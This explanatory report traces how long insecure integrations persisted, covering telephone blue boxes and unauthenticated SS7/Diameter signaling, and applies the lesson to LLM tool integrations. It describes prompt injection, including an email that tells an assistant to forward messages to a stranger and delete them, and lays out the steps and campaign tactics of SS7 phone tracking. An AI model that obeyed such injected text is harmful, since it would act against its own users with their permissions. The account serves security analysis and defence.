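# How Long Insecure Integration Patterns Persist Once They Are Installed, and What This Implies for LLM Tool Integrations

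## What is an insecure integration pattern, and how is its lifetime measured?

An insecure integration pattern is a way of connecting systems that trusts anyone or anything able to reach the connection, so an outsider can send commands or read data. Audible tones once controlled the long-distance telephone network, and callers could imitate them. Email servers accepted whatever sender name a message carried. Telnet, an early tool for operating a remote computer, sends passwords as readable text. Mobile operators exchange messages over SS7, a system that does not check who sent them. These patterns stayed in use for years, often decades, after engineers knew about the flaws.

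Companies are now connecting large language models (LLMs, programs trained on large amounts of text that respond to requests in ordinary language) to mailboxes, databases and other software. Many of these connections also have known flaws. One way to estimate how long these flaws will persist is to measure how long flaws in older connections did, which requires first defining what it means for a flaw to persist.

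### Protocols, authentication and the installed base

Suppose that a pharmacy accepts prescriptions by fax. The pharmacy and nearby clinics follow a protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages, which specifies the form to use, where to write the drug and dose, and the number to dial. When a form arrives, the pharmacist may call the clinic back, on a number already on file, to make sure that the clinic sent it. This is authentication, which NIST, the US standards agency, defines as "verifying the identity of a user, process, or device". With encryption, a separate protection, the clinic scrambles the form with a secret key, and only a machine with the matching key can make it readable again. Neither protection replaces the other. For example, if the pharmacy gives a key to anyone who asks, a forger can encrypt a prescription just as a doctor can.

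A pharmacy that fills faxed prescriptions without calling the clinic back to check them has an insecure integration pattern, because anyone who knows the fax number and the layout of the form can order drugs. The owner may want to stop, but the fax machines, printed forms, clinics' routines and contracts that mention fax all depend on the old arrangement. Together they make up its installed base, which is hard for any one pharmacy or clinic to leave on its own. A pharmacy that refuses faxes loses the clinics that have no other way to send prescriptions, and a clinic that buys a secure system has nobody to send to until the pharmacies buy it too.

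The missing check is a flaw in the design. By contrast, a machine that prints the wrong patient's name on every tenth page has an implementation bug, which its manufacturer can fix in that model without consulting anyone else. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) likewise distinguishes vulnerabilities in a system's design or specification from those in its implementation and those in its operation and management. Its entry on WEP, an early encryption scheme for wireless networks, describes several design flaws, to which manufacturers and users often added mistakes of their own. Because of the design flaws, a WEP network would have been insecure even with perfect code.

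*Avoiding the Top 10 Security Flaws*, from the IEEE Center for Secure Design, an initiative started in 2014, says that the field had looked harder for bugs than for design flaws. Bugs are numerous, but small and easy to find with scanning tools. Design flaws are more fundamental and cost more to change, according to SANS's *Different Ways of Looking at Security Bugs*, which follows the software security author Gary McGraw. Shirey notes that people may tolerate a known vulnerability when attacks are difficult or attackers would gain little, but that this stops being reasonable once attacks are easy and the system has many users. An insecure pattern can therefore be reasonable to accept when engineers install it but no longer reasonable twenty years later, when it is widely used.

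### Two places where an LLM tool integration can fail

An LLM by itself produces only text. To let it act, developers place it inside an application that passes some of that text to other software as commands. An LLM tool integration is a connection through which the model reads outside data or calls outside software. Many of these integrations use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. MCP lets AI applications (clients) find and call tools on servers.

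For example, a user asks an assistant with a mail tool and a calendar tool to add the meeting from Anna's email to the calendar. The application sends the model the user's request, the developer's standing instructions and a description of each tool. The model produces a request for Anna's email. The application forwards this request to the mail server and adds the returned text to everything the model has received so far. The model uses this longer text to produce a request for the calendar tool, with a title, date and hour. The calendar server then makes the entry.

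If the calendar server requires no credentials, meaning a password, key or other proof of who is calling, anybody who can reach it over the network can add entries and read the existing ones. An attacker doesn't need a language model to do this. The pharmacy's fax number has the same flaw, and ordinary authentication would fix it.

Trust can also fail in the model's handling of the email. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, gives an example in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), on his blog Schneier on Security. An assistant that manages a mailbox receives and obeys a message telling it to forward the three most interesting recent emails to a stranger, delete them, and then delete the message itself. This is prompt injection, in which a model treats text in its input as an instruction although no authorized person gave it. Server credentials don't prevent this, because the assistant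 has valid ones. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024), a Microsoft study, Hines, Lopez and colleagues point out that the attacker's instructions run in the user's session, with the user's permissions. The same failure can happen without malice, when a model carries out an innocent instruction that was meant for the email's human reader.

This happens because an LLM receives one continuous stream of tokens (words and pieces of words), and nothing in the stream reliably separates the user's request from Anna's prose. To measure the effect, Hines and colleagues generated 1,000 documents, each with a planted line telling the model to forget its task and reply with a single keyword. With no defense, GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave the keyword about half the time or more when the task was to summarize the document. That figure can't be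 applied to current models, but they still receive requests and documents in the same stream. *Where Does MCP Security End?* (2026) describes how MCP puts tool descriptions, documents and tool outputs into one shared context, in the same natural language as the instructions that govern the assistant. Even a tool description can therefore contain instructions to the model.

### The comparison with the telephone network

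*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) reports that Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field meant for a name or a search term. The database receives the query and the contents of the field as one string and runs all of it.

Schneier's essay of May 2024 gives an older example, from the telephone network. In the 1960s, a caller who played a 2,600-hertz tone into an AT&T pay phone could make calls without paying. AT&T could change its signaling tones, complicate them or try to keep them secret, but it could not stop this class of fraud, because commands to the telephone switch traveled along the same path as voices. Engineers call this in-band signaling. It sends control commands through the same channel as content, so content can imitate commands. SS7, which became a standard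 in the 1980s, fixed the problem by giving commands their own channel. Schneier sees the same mixing of commands and content in language models. Developers can block any particular malicious prompt once they have seen it, but there is an endless supply of others.

He also notes that AT&T could separate commands from voices, whereas an LLM is useful precisely because the data it reads changes what it does. He expects piecemeal defenses until a researcher finds a way to separate data from commands. Almost two years later, in February 2026, Schneier on Security's *The Promptware Kill Chain* still described prompt injection as something nobody can currently fix.

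Others had drawn the comparison shortly before him. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, February 2024) treats the free phone call as one of the earliest injection attacks and prompt injection as a recent example of the same kind. It argues that the most robust solution in each of the older cases was to present control and data separately. Hines and colleagues drew a harsher comparison in March. Telephone signals used frequencies set apart from the voice, which prevented accidents though not fraud, whereas an LLM receives instructions and data through the same channel with no such separation.

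The broadest account is *Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025), by Austria's national computer emergency response team, CERT.at. Its long list of cases in which a system took data for commands begins with the 2,600-hertz tone and includes SQL injection, scripts smuggled into web pages, and Microsoft Office macros. It also describes a chief executive who forwarded a fraudulent email to a secretary with the words "please handle this". The executive wanted the secretary to judge whether the email was genuine, but the secretary took the message as an order to do what the email demanded. Software can recognize SQL or C code and make it harmless, but almost any English sentence might be an instruction to an LLM. CERT.at concludes that the industry is repeating fifty years of mistakes with a technology that has the mistake built in.

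Telephone switches and LLMs both accept commands through the channel that carries content, so anyone who can supply content can issue commands. The telephone network kept using tones as commands long after outsiders had learned to imitate them, so LLM tool integrations may also keep their flaw for a long time. Schneier and CERT.at argue that the two share this mechanism, but neither estimates how long the flaw will last. Their comparison also covers only prompt injection. A tool server that requires no credentials more closely resembles unauthenticated email and SS7.

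### Five dates for every case

An old technology goes out of use in stages, so there is no single measure of how long it lasted. Five milestones make the cases comparable. The table uses invented years for the pharmacy's fax.

| Milestone | What has happened by then | Invented year |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw publicly known | Someone has published or demonstrated the weakness | 1980 |
| Replacement available | Users can obtain a safer form that does the same job | 1988 |
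| Replacement used by the majority | More than half of the activity has moved to the safer form | 1998 |
| Old form refused by default | Systems reject the old form unless somebody deliberately allows it | 2008 |
| Last known use | The latest date on which anyone has observed the old form at work | 2025 |

The insecure fax lasted 18, 28 or 45 years after the flaw became public, depending on which endpoint is used. After 18 years, most prescriptions went through the secure system, so this figure describes the typical prescription. After 28 years, pharmacies refused plain faxes. This figure matters more to a forger, who until then could send a plain fax in the name of any clinic, including one that had switched to the secure system long before. Forgers could do this because of backward compatibility, the continued acceptance of the old form so that systems which have not changed still work.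 After 45 years, the last few machines were gone, which matters mainly to the people who ran or depended on them.

The "majority" date depends on whether we count messages or installations, and the two dates may be years apart where a few large clinics send most of the prescriptions. A replacement can exist before anyone publishes the flaw. The last known use is only the last that somebody noticed, so new evidence can only move it later. If a pattern is still in service, it has no date of last use, and we know only its minimum lifetime.

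### Half-life, hazard rate and exposure count

Two measures describe how fast insecure installations decline between the milestones. The half-life is the time it takes for half of the remaining installations to disappear. The hazard rate is the share of the remaining installations that disappear in a given period, such as a year. If 1,000 pharmacies accept plain faxes and the hazard rate is 20 percent a year, 200 stop in the first year and 160 of the remaining 800 stop in the second. After *t* years, 1,000 × 0.8^*t* still accept them, so the half-life is about 3.1 years.

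A constant hazard rate means a constant half-life. In real installed bases the rate seldom stays constant, because those who can change easily do so early, and those who remain find it harder. The table compares a constant rate of 20 percent a year with one that drops to 5 percent after the fifth year.

| Year | Pharmacies left at a steady 20% | Pharmacies left if the rate drops to 5% after year 5 |
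|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 512 | 512 |
| 5 | 328 | 328 |
| 10 | 107 | 254 |
| 20 | 12 | 152 |

The two columns are indistinguishable for the first five years. Someone who measured the half-life in year 3 and projected it forward would predict a dozen remaining pharmacies in year 20, but the slower course leaves 152. Those 152 are the long tail, the small share of installations that remains for years after most have moved.

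Software patching follows the same pattern. *The Laws of Vulnerabilities 2.0* (Kandek, 2009) analyzed 104 million scans that the security company Qualys ran in 2008 for about 3,500 organizations. Critical vulnerabilities had a half-life of 29.5 days overall, 21 in service companies and 51 in manufacturing. At the overall rate, less than 1 percent should have remained after seven months, but the level settled at 5 to 10 percent. Kandek explains this by old applications that prevented some updates, and by administrators who forgot some machines or set up new ones from old copies of the software, which brought the flaw back. The Slammer worm spread in 2003 through a hole that Microsoft had already patched, and in 2009 sensors still detected more than 70,000 infected machines, some of them newly infected.

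More recently, Qualys reported in a press release with data for 2025 that 85 percent of vulnerable systems were unpatched at disclosure, 33 percent after 21 days and 12 percent after 90 days. If both periods are counted from disclosure, the half-life was about 15 days until day 21 and about 47 days from then until day 90.

All of these numbers concern bugs, which an administrator can usually patch alone. Fixing a design flaw in a protocol often requires changing both ends of a connection, so we can't use half-lives in days to estimate how long an insecure integration pattern will last. The slowing may still carry over. The arithmetic also assumes that nobody adds insecure installations. While a technology is still spreading, the number of insecure installations can rise even as owners repair theirs, so a half-life makes sense only for a fixed group followed over time.

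Most public figures on insecure systems are exposure counts, meaning the number of insecure systems that an internet-wide scan can reach. These counts omit private networks, which distorts both the total and the trend. Qualys' *The Laws of Vulnerabilities*, an earlier paper in the series, found a half-life of 19 days on external systems and 48 days on internal ones. At those rates, about 4 percent of the external flaws would remain after 90 days, compared with 27 percent of the internal ones. An exposure count would show the problem nearly solved while more than a quarter of the internal flaws remained. Exposure counts also miss some insecure LLM tool integrations. Although a scan can find a calendar server that requires no credentials, it cannot find an assistant that will follow instructions in an email, because the assistant may have no address on the open internet and reads the attack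 from an ordinary mailbox.

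## How long did audible tones control the telephone network?

Tones still controlled telephone calls in the township of Wawina, Minnesota, in June 2006. That was about 45 years after AT&T, which dominated the American network, found the first device for imitating the tones. Most long-distance lines had changed much earlier, after AT&T began moving its commands from the voice path to separate data links in 1976. The table applies the five milestones to the US long-distance network.

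| Milestone | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw publicly known | 1960–1961 | A Bell journal describes the signaling in full; AT&T finds the first imitation device |
| Replacement available | May 1976 | The first two exchanges exchange commands over a data link |
| Replacement used by the majority | By 1985 | AT&T's plan for 80 percent of trunks between long-distance exchanges |
| Old form refused by default | No single date | Each trunk stopped obeying tones when AT&T converted it |
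| Last known use | 15 June 2006 | Wawina |

The majority date comes from a plan published in 1978, not from a later count, so it could be wrong by some years. Even so, a third of the 45 years had passed before AT&T put a replacement into service.

### A normal call and a free one

A trunk is a circuit between two telephone exchanges, the buildings whose switches connect calls. On short trunks, the exchanges signaled by changing a direct current. Many long-distance trunks were too long for this or had no wires to carry the current. Newell and Weaver (1951), in *Single-Frequency Signaling System for Supervision and Dialing over Long-Distance Telephone Trunks*, described a system that used a tone instead. Weaver and Newell (1954), in *In-Band Single-Frequency Signaling*, added a version at 2,600 cycles per second, or hertz. With this version, a call went as follows:

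1. While a trunk is idle, each exchange sends a steady 2,600-hertz tone to the other.
2. To start a call, the exchange on the caller's side stops its tone. The far exchange detects the silence and prepares to receive a number.
3. The near exchange sends the number by multi-frequency signaling, a faster code in which each digit is a pair of tones. Six tones make fifteen possible pairs, enough for the ten digits and for control signals such as those that open and close a number.
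4. When somebody answers, the far exchange stops its own tone and charging begins.
5. When the caller hangs up, the near exchange restores its tone and the far exchange disconnects.

Ritchie and Menard (1978), in *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling*, report that these two kinds of tone still dominated signaling between long-distance exchanges.

Because this was in-band signaling, a caller's sounds also reached the far exchange. A blue box was a small device with 12 or 13 buttons that produced the tones used to control the exchange. *Vulnerabilities of Telecommunications Systems to Unauthorized Use* (Shafer, 1977), a US General Accounting Office report, gives prices from $50. The user dialed a toll-free number and sent the 2,600-hertz tone before it rang. The far exchange disconnected the toll-free call, as though the caller had hung up. When the tone stopped, the exchange began a new call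 and waited for a number, which the user entered on the box. The local exchange did not detect the change because the caller's telephone was still off the hook, so its billing equipment recorded only the toll-free call.

### Why AT&T could not change or hide the tones

Weaver and Newell studied false signals closely but treated them as accidents. In one series of observations on trunks from New York, they counted 69 false signals, including 48 from speech and two from adults whistling. At 2,600 hertz, the long *e* in "feet" caused over 90 percent of the imitations by speech. They preferred a high frequency because voices imitate it less often, and they designed the receiver to ignore the tone if there was too much sound at other frequencies. A blue box passed this test easily because it produced a clean tone, with little sound at other frequencies.

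As Schneier noted, new tones would not have stopped the fraud, because they would still have shared a path with the caller's voice. Introducing them would also have required AT&T to alter the equipment at both ends of each voice channel.

Keeping the signaling secret was also impractical. Shafer counts about 1,800 telephone carriers in the United States, and their equipment had to work together. AT&T's *Notes on Distance Dialing* (1975), a guide for the whole industry, lists the signaling requirements among the most important things other companies needed to know.

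Bell engineers had also described the tones in print. *Signaling Systems for Control of Telephone Switching* (Breen and Dahlbom, 1960) appeared in their journal in November 1960, when about 15 million Bell telephones had access to nationwide dialing. A reader named Barclay came across the issue less than a week after it came out, according to IEEE Spectrum (2013). AT&T found its first blue box in 1961, and the color of that box gave the device its name, according to Gum and Oxford's *Fun with Dick and Jane* in AT&T's magazine.

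Ten years later, in October 1971, an article in Esquire brought the boxes to a mass readership. In the text, which Slate's *Secrets of the Little Blue Box* (2011) reprints, one builder said he finished a working box about twelve hours after seeing the tones in a Bell journal. He added that Bell had since withdrawn that issue from engineering libraries, but too late. History of Phone Phreaking's *Some Historical Documents* lists a front-page Wall Street Journal story from January 1976, on the spread of blue boxes to "the well-heeled", among the landmarks of the period.

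### Monitoring and prosecution

AT&T could not remove the flaw, so it looked for the people who exploited it. Gum and Oxford describe automatic units that Bell Laboratories developed in the 1960s to scan trunks for signs of fraud. These units showed that illegal calling was widespread and led to the first successful prosecutions, many of them against people connected with organized crime.

Catching an individual took more work. Full Disclosure's *Death of the Blue Box* (1991) reprints testimony to the National Wiretap Commission, a federal inquiry of the 1970s, on how a telephone company in Las Vegas did it. The company searched computer printouts of calls to toll-free numbers for implausibly long ones, such as a half-hour call to an airline's information desk. It then attached a recorder to the suspect's line to confirm the use of a blue box. The FBI obtained a search warrant, and agents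 waited nearby until a technician told them the box was in use. Between April and October 1973, the company gave the FBI about 32 numbers, and five cases led to indictments.

An FBI agent told the commission that this would be almost impossible in a large city, where agents could not reach a high-rise apartment within one to five minutes. AT&T's lawyer agreed. The company had been involved in about a thousand cases over a decade, and most lacked such favorable circumstances. Identifying the telephone used for the calls did not prove who had made them. Federal law at the time did not prohibit owning a blue box, so prosecutors had to show that the defendant had used it.

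Shafer reports that arrests at two carriers still rose each year from 1970 through 1975, totaling 617, with 346 convictions. For 1976 alone, Gum and Oxford report 160 arrests and 144 convictions. The rise may reflect better detection as much as more fraud, but it does not suggest that prosecution was ending the use of blue boxes. According to an April 1978 newspaper article, *Captain Crunch's secrets, or beating the phone system*, monitoring equipment still did not cover the whole network. People who used pay phones and kept their calls short were hard to catch.

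### Did fraud drive the replacement?

The permanent remedy was common channel signaling, in which exchanges send the commands for many trunks over one data link between their computers. Callers have no access to that link. AT&T's first version used a link of 2,400 bits per second and still sent a 2,010-hertz tone over each voice path to test the path, but the tone was not a command, so callers could not place a call by imitating it.

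AT&T's figures don't support the idea that blue boxes forced this change. Gum and Oxford put the Bell System's yearly losses from long-distance fraud at about $27 million, around 1978. Losses that AT&T could prove and attribute to electronic devices came to about $1 million, although they thought the real total might be many times greater. The other main methods of fraud were using false credit card numbers and charging calls to somebody else's account, neither of which required tones.

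Ritchie and Menard list four faults of tone signaling. It was slow, it could convey few kinds of message, it was open to interference, and it required costly equipment at each end of every voice channel. They mention fraud briefly under interference, alongside equipment failures that could disrupt a whole exchange.

The benefits they expected were mostly commercial. Dahlbom and Ryan, in a companion article, estimated that a typical long-distance call would take one to two seconds to set up instead of about ten. Most of the gain came from the new signaling, and the rest from faster electronic switches. The new signaling also freed trunks. Under the old system, a caller who reached a busy number occupied the long-distance circuit while listening to the busy tone. With common channel signaling, an exchange near the caller could supply the tone, and the network could release the circuit at once.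 AT&T also planned more versatile toll-free service, and automatic credit card and collect calls that a computer would check against a database. The database may have promised more protection against fraud than the end of the blue box did, since two of the three main types of fraud involved credit cards and third-party billing.

Bohacek, Kalro and Tomko, who planned the conversion, also calculated a net capital saving for the Bell System, mainly because converted trunks no longer needed tone equipment at each end. It was often worth converting even an exchange that AT&T intended to scrap two or three years later. The planners expected income from new services to exceed these savings eventually.

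AT&T had reasons to play down fraud in a public journal, so its silence proves little. Better evidence is that the idea of a separate signaling channel was decades older than the blue box. In 1922 Bell companies began a trial between New York and Philadelphia in which one telegraph circuit carried the signals for 30 telephone trunks, and the equipment stayed in service through the 1940s. It did not spread widely because few routes had enough trunks to justify it and the mechanical parts were expensive to maintain. By 1954 some transmission systems sent their control tone at 3,700 hertz, just outside the voice path, but Bell preferred 2,600 hertz for nationwide dialing because a tone inside the voice path worked on any line that could carry a conversation.

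According to Ritchie and Menard, studies had for years found no workable alternative to the tones for electromechanical exchanges, which suited the tones well and represented a very large investment. In the early 1960s, engineers recognized that electronic switches would eventually predominate and would need faster signaling to reach their full potential. Work on common channel signaling began then, a decade before Esquire made blue boxes famous. Dahlbom and Ryan count the end of fraudulent manipulation among the benefits of the change, but the business case did not depend on security.

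### How AT&T converted its exchanges

In May 1976, a new exchange in Madison, Wisconsin, and one in Chicago began sending each other commands over a data link. A trunk could use the new method only if the exchanges at both ends had it. If trunks were spread evenly among exchanges and AT&T converted half of the exchanges at random, only a quarter of the trunks would have a converted exchange at each end. Early conversions would therefore bring little benefit. The pharmacy and the clinics faced the same difficulty with their fax machines.

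AT&T could plan for the network as a whole because it owned the laboratories that designed the system, the factory that built it, the long-distance lines and many of the local companies. An exchange that gained little from converting early would still convert if the network benefited.

In 1973 the planners wrote a computer program to choose the order in which to convert exchanges. The program maximized the number of trunks using the new signaling, given that a group of trunks could use it only if AT&T had converted the exchanges at both ends. It solved this separately for each year and kept the previous years' conversions in place. The operating companies then adjusted the schedule to local conditions, which made little difference because many schedules gave nearly the same result.

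Limits on manufacturing, installation and capital meant that even a single owner could convert only about 30 of the older exchanges a year. Common channel signaling also required an exchange with a computer, so many older exchanges could not use it until they were replaced. According to AT&T's 1975 guide, telephone equipment is expensive and stays in service for a long time. The company converted 27 older exchanges in 1977 and expected to have the system in more than a hundred long-distance exchanges by 1980. Shafer reported in 1977 that full implementation would take until the 1980s and 1990s.

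During the conversion, blue boxes still worked on the trunks that AT&T had not yet converted. Dahlbom and Ryan promised an end to this kind of fraud only if every link in the network used the new signaling. SS7, the successor to AT&T's system, spread in the 1980s, but toll fraud continued by other means. A 1996 industry press release, Verizon's *First Anniversary Of Alliance To Outfox Phone Fraud Is Celebrated*, predicted that businesses would lose $1.5 billion that year through their own equipment. Criminals commonly broke into company switchboards and sold calls from them.

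### Undersea cables and the last American trunk

No single company could plan the conversion of international lines. After the first Atlantic telephone cable opened in 1956, AT&T and the British, French and German post offices designed a tone system for it. The international telephone standards committee, the CCITT, adopted a modified version as System No. 5, or C5, after studies from 1960 to 1964. Its control tones, at 2,400 and 2,600 hertz, traveled in the voice path. By 1964, AT&T had known about blue boxes for about three years. Several participants doubted that the system would be adequate, but Dahlbom and Ryan do not list fraud among the main objections, which were delays, slow signaling and too few signals.

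The CCITT began work on a replacement almost immediately. It approved a common channel system, No. 6, in 1968 and issued the final specification in 1972 after field trials with eleven organizations. In 1978, C5 still controlled calls on all undersea cables and on satellite circuits. AT&T expected to start using No. 6 for international calls that year. To retire C5 on a cable, the carriers at both ends had to switch systems. These dates give only a minimum for how long C5 lasted. It was still in general use 17 years after the first blue box and six years after its replacement had a final specification.

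Small independent companies were also among the last to give up audible tones. AT&T's *Notes on the Network* (1980) describes the American network as a partnership between Bell and independent companies, with many types of equipment. One common channel signaling link could serve 1,500 trunks, and its economics depended on having many trunks. The telephone company in Wawina, Minnesota, had fewer than 40 customers. Telephone World's *Wawina, MN Telephone Sounds* does not explain why the company waited so long to switch, but an exchange of that size had little to gain from faster call setup or from freeing trunks.

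Wawina's connection to the outside world ran over N2 carrier, an analog transmission system that used both the 2,600-hertz tone and multi-frequency signaling, until a digital line replaced it on 15 June 2006. Telephone World says it was "supposedly" the last such system in the continental United States. In its final months, 45 years after the first blue box, enthusiasts recorded themselves using tones from a laptop to seize the trunk and dial. But the exchange accepted only seven digits and connected them only to other numbers in Wawina, so callers could no longer use the tones to make free long-distance calls.

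## Why do mobile networks still accept unauthenticated SS7 messages?

SS7 stopped callers from sending commands to the telephone network, but the commands it carries include no proof of who sent them. Operators still accept these commands, 18 years after a researcher publicly showed how to misuse them, because international roaming and text messages depend on them and no operator can add the missing proof alone.

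| Milestone | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw publicly known | December 2008 | Tobias Engel demonstrates phone tracking through SS7 at a Berlin conference |
| Replacement available | About 2010, on paper | 4G networks open with Diameter, a protocol that supports authentication |
| Replacement used by the majority | Not reached | Operators have largely left Diameter's protections unused |
| Old form refused by default | Not reached | Firewalls block suspicious messages, but not every unauthenticated one |
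| Last known use | Still in service in 2026 | Roaming, text messages and emergency services |

The 18 years are a minimum, because SS7 is still in use and somebody may have described the flaw before Engel did.

### A network for telephone companies only

The CCITT, a standards committee, published the first SS7 specification in 1980. Most countries then had one dominant telephone company, so the companies on the network knew one another. SS7's designers assumed that only operators would use it and that they could be trusted, according to *Global Titles and Mobile Network Security*, a 2025 decision by the UK communications regulator Ofcom. *Bad Connection*, an April 2026 study by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, reports that as a result, a network receiving an SS7 message cannot verify who sent it or detect whether somebody altered it on the way, and the contents are not encrypted.

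Two later changes made the assumption dangerous. In the early 1990s, 2G mobile networks adopted SS7 and added commands for finding a subscriber, because a network must locate a phone before it can deliver a call. Governments also opened telephone markets to competition. The US Telecommunications Act of 1996 required established companies to connect with new competitors, and most of the European Union opened its markets in 1998.

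More than a thousand mobile operators now exchange SS7 messages. According to Citizen Lab, many other businesses also have access, including companies that send bulk text messages or look up which network a number belongs to. Some of them send SS7 queries for their own customers, so those customers can reach the SS7 network without being operators.

### How a stranger can locate a phone

Suppose that a company with access to the SS7 network wants to locate somebody abroad and knows only the person's phone number.

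1. The company asks the phone's home network for the subscriber's identity number, which is stored on the SIM card. Networks routinely ask for this number when they need to deliver a text message.
2. Intermediary carriers relay the request to the home network. They find it by its Global Title, a number in the format of a mobile phone number that operators use as an address for network equipment. The request also contains a Global Title for the sender.
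3. The home network looks up the subscriber and returns the identity number to the sender's Global Title.
4. The company uses the identity number to ask which cell, the area served by one antenna site, the phone is in.
5. The network returns the cell's identity. By Citizen Lab's estimate, this places a phone within about a kilometer in a city and up to a hundred kilometers in the countryside.

SS7 itself does not check whether the sender of a message is the operator to which the Global Title belongs. The receiving network can refuse a suspicious request, but refusing all such requests would also disrupt roaming.

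Some operators lease their Global Titles to other businesses for a fee, so an attacker may not need to forge one. Ofcom lists many legitimate uses for leased Global Titles, such as selling mobile service over another operator's antennas and sending appointment reminders. But a leased Global Title identifies the operator that owns it to the receiving network, not the business using it. If that business's messages also bypass the operator's network, the operator cannot monitor them.

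### From demonstration to bank theft

Engel's talk at the Chaos Communication Congress in 2008 showed that an outsider with SS7 access could roughly locate a phone. At the same conference in December 2014, Engel and another German researcher, Karsten Nohl, separately showed that outsiders could also use SS7 to intercept calls and text messages. In May 2017, the German operator O2-Telefónica confirmed that criminals had done this for money. They had already obtained customers' bank login details, and in January they used SS7 to redirect the text messages containing the codes that authorized transfers.

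A little over eight years passed between a public demonstration and a confirmed theft from ordinary customers. The theft did not end the practice either. Ofcom's 2025 decision still lists intercepting login codes and tracking locations among the known uses of British Global Titles.

### Why Diameter did not end the problem

4G networks exchange commands through Diameter, and most 5G networks still use it for international roaming. Diameter supports encryption and lets operators' networks authenticate each other. According to Citizen Lab, operators have largely failed to implement these protections and continue to trust one another as they did under SS7. They also rarely check messages against IR.21 documents, in which each operator tells its roaming partners which addresses and carriers it uses.

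Citizen Lab blames an industry that puts efficiency, availability and revenue before security. Authentication also works only when both ends of a connection have it, as with AT&T's data links, and nobody can order two operators in different countries to adopt it. An operator that rejected every unauthenticated message would cut off its customers travelling in any country where its partners had not adopted authentication, and those customers would blame their own operator.

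Authentication is also difficult because Diameter messages pass from one carrier to the next. Even if neighboring carriers authenticate each other, the receiving network relies on a carrier further back to have checked the original sender. Citizen Lab describes a location request that combined the name of a machine at AIS, a Thai operator, with the network name of China Unicom. The two names should always belong to the same operator, but Syniverse, one of the large companies that carry such messages between operators, passed the request on.

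Backward compatibility also exposes 4G customers to attacks through SS7. Many operators register a phone on their 4G and 2G/3G networks at the same time, so that it can switch to 2G or 3G where 4G coverage ends. Ofcom notes that SS7 can therefore reveal a person's location even when they are not using 2G or 3G. An attacker with access to both SS7 and Diameter, the 4G signalling protocol, can try one if the other fails.

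### Why firewalls came first

A signaling firewall sits at the edge of an operator's network and discards messages that break certain rules, such as types of request that no foreign network has reason to send. An operator can install one without asking any partner to change, and start protecting its own subscribers at once. Firewalls spread first because authentication protects an operator only as its partners adopt it too. Citizen Lab reports that operators began to install firewalls for SS7 after tracking was publicly reported and the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, issued guidance. They later added firewalls for Diameter.

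Ofcom explains that firewalls can't fully solve the problem, partly because some attacks use the same types of message as legitimate services. Blocking every such message would also block roaming customers. Attackers also spread their requests over Global Titles from several networks so that no single address attracts attention.

The number of operators that filter effectively is hard to estimate. Citizen Lab cites industry surveys that found operators were slow to deploy defenses and had limited protection against attacks that combine SS7 with Diameter, but it gives no percentage. There is also no count of exposed SS7 systems, because SS7 messages travel over private networks. Outsiders learn about attacks mainly when operators or their suppliers share records.

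Firewalls may also keep SS7 in use longer. An operator that can block the most obvious attacks has less reason to pay for a replacement, and even less as filtering improves.

### Two tracking campaigns

Citizen Lab obtained such records from Cellusys, which supplies signaling firewalls, and from other companies in the industry. It compared the messages with operators' IR.21 documents and routing data to see where they had entered the network. It found two long-running campaigns, which it attributes to two separate groups it calls STA1 and STA2. It suspects that both are commercial surveillance companies.

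On 25 November 2024, STA1 spent almost four hours trying to locate a well-known company executive who was a customer of a Middle Eastern operator. It first sent two SS7 requests for the customer's identity number, which the operator's firewall blocked. Then, within three minutes, it sent location requests under the names of operators in Cambodia, Mozambique, Sweden, Italy, Liechtenstein and Uganda. When these failed, it switched to Diameter and sent 25 requests under British and Israeli identities, then returned to SS7 with a different type of query. After a two-hour pause, it sent the mismatched Thai and Chinese request that Syniverse let through. In all, it used the identities of eleven operators. Citizen Lab links more than 500 tracking attempts since November 2022 to the same group.

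STA2 also attacked the phone itself. On 11 February 2025 it sent one SS7 location request, and four minutes later a text message that the phone would not have displayed. The message contained instructions for the SIM card to find out which cell the phone was in and text back the answer. The security company Enea had exposed this technique, called SIMjacker, in 2019. A firewall blocked the message, and STA2 then turned to Diameter, using the identities of operators in Africa and Europe.

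Citizen Lab counts more than 15,700 tracking attempts by STA2 since October 2022. Its yearly figures, which end in 2025, add up to 14,171, and it does not explain the difference.

| Protocol | October 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS7 | 103 | 9,939 | 218 | 91 |
| Diameter | 109 | 697 | 392 | 2,622 |

SS7 accounted for 93 percent of one group's attempts to locate phones in 2023 and 3 percent in 2025. The change may reflect a new customer or target as much as a deliberate move away from SS7. Still, it shows that an attacker can continue with little use of SS7, because Diameter can provide the same information. The figures count attempts, whether or not a phone was located. They come from firewall records, which include many failed attempts and omit attacks on operators without firewalls, where requests are more likely to succeed.

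Public exposure did little to stop attacks from one leased address. In 2023, Citizen Lab named the address, a Global Title, as a frequent source of tracking requests. It was in a range belonging to Telenabler, a Swedish company that leases out Global Titles. From October 2023 to April 2025, the same address sent more than 1,700 further attack messages, over 92 percent of them for location tracking.

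The networks of 019Mobile in Israel, Airtel Jersey in the Channel Islands, and Tango Networks UK appeared repeatedly as entry or transit points. Citizen Lab wrote to all three operators. Only 019Mobile replied, after the deadline, and Citizen Lab says the reply does not change its conclusions. Citizen Lab does not accuse the operators of taking part in the attacks, because attackers can forge an operator's identity or get access through an intermediary, and it says it does not believe 019Mobile conducted them.

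The routes that messages took are some evidence of such intermediaries. Citizen Lab compared the routes of messages from ten SS7 sender addresses with the carriers that the addresses' owners had declared. For five of the addresses, the messages had entered through a different carrier. A receiving operator or a carrier could have noticed the mismatch without any new protocol, but only by checking the declared routes.

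### The British ban on leasing

The GSMA tried to limit the abuse with a voluntary code of conduct for leasing Global Titles, but Ofcom concluded that neither the code nor the owners' technical controls had worked. Global Titles made from British mobile numbers had become one of the largest and most persistent sources of malicious signaling in the world, partly because foreign networks assumed British operators were safe.

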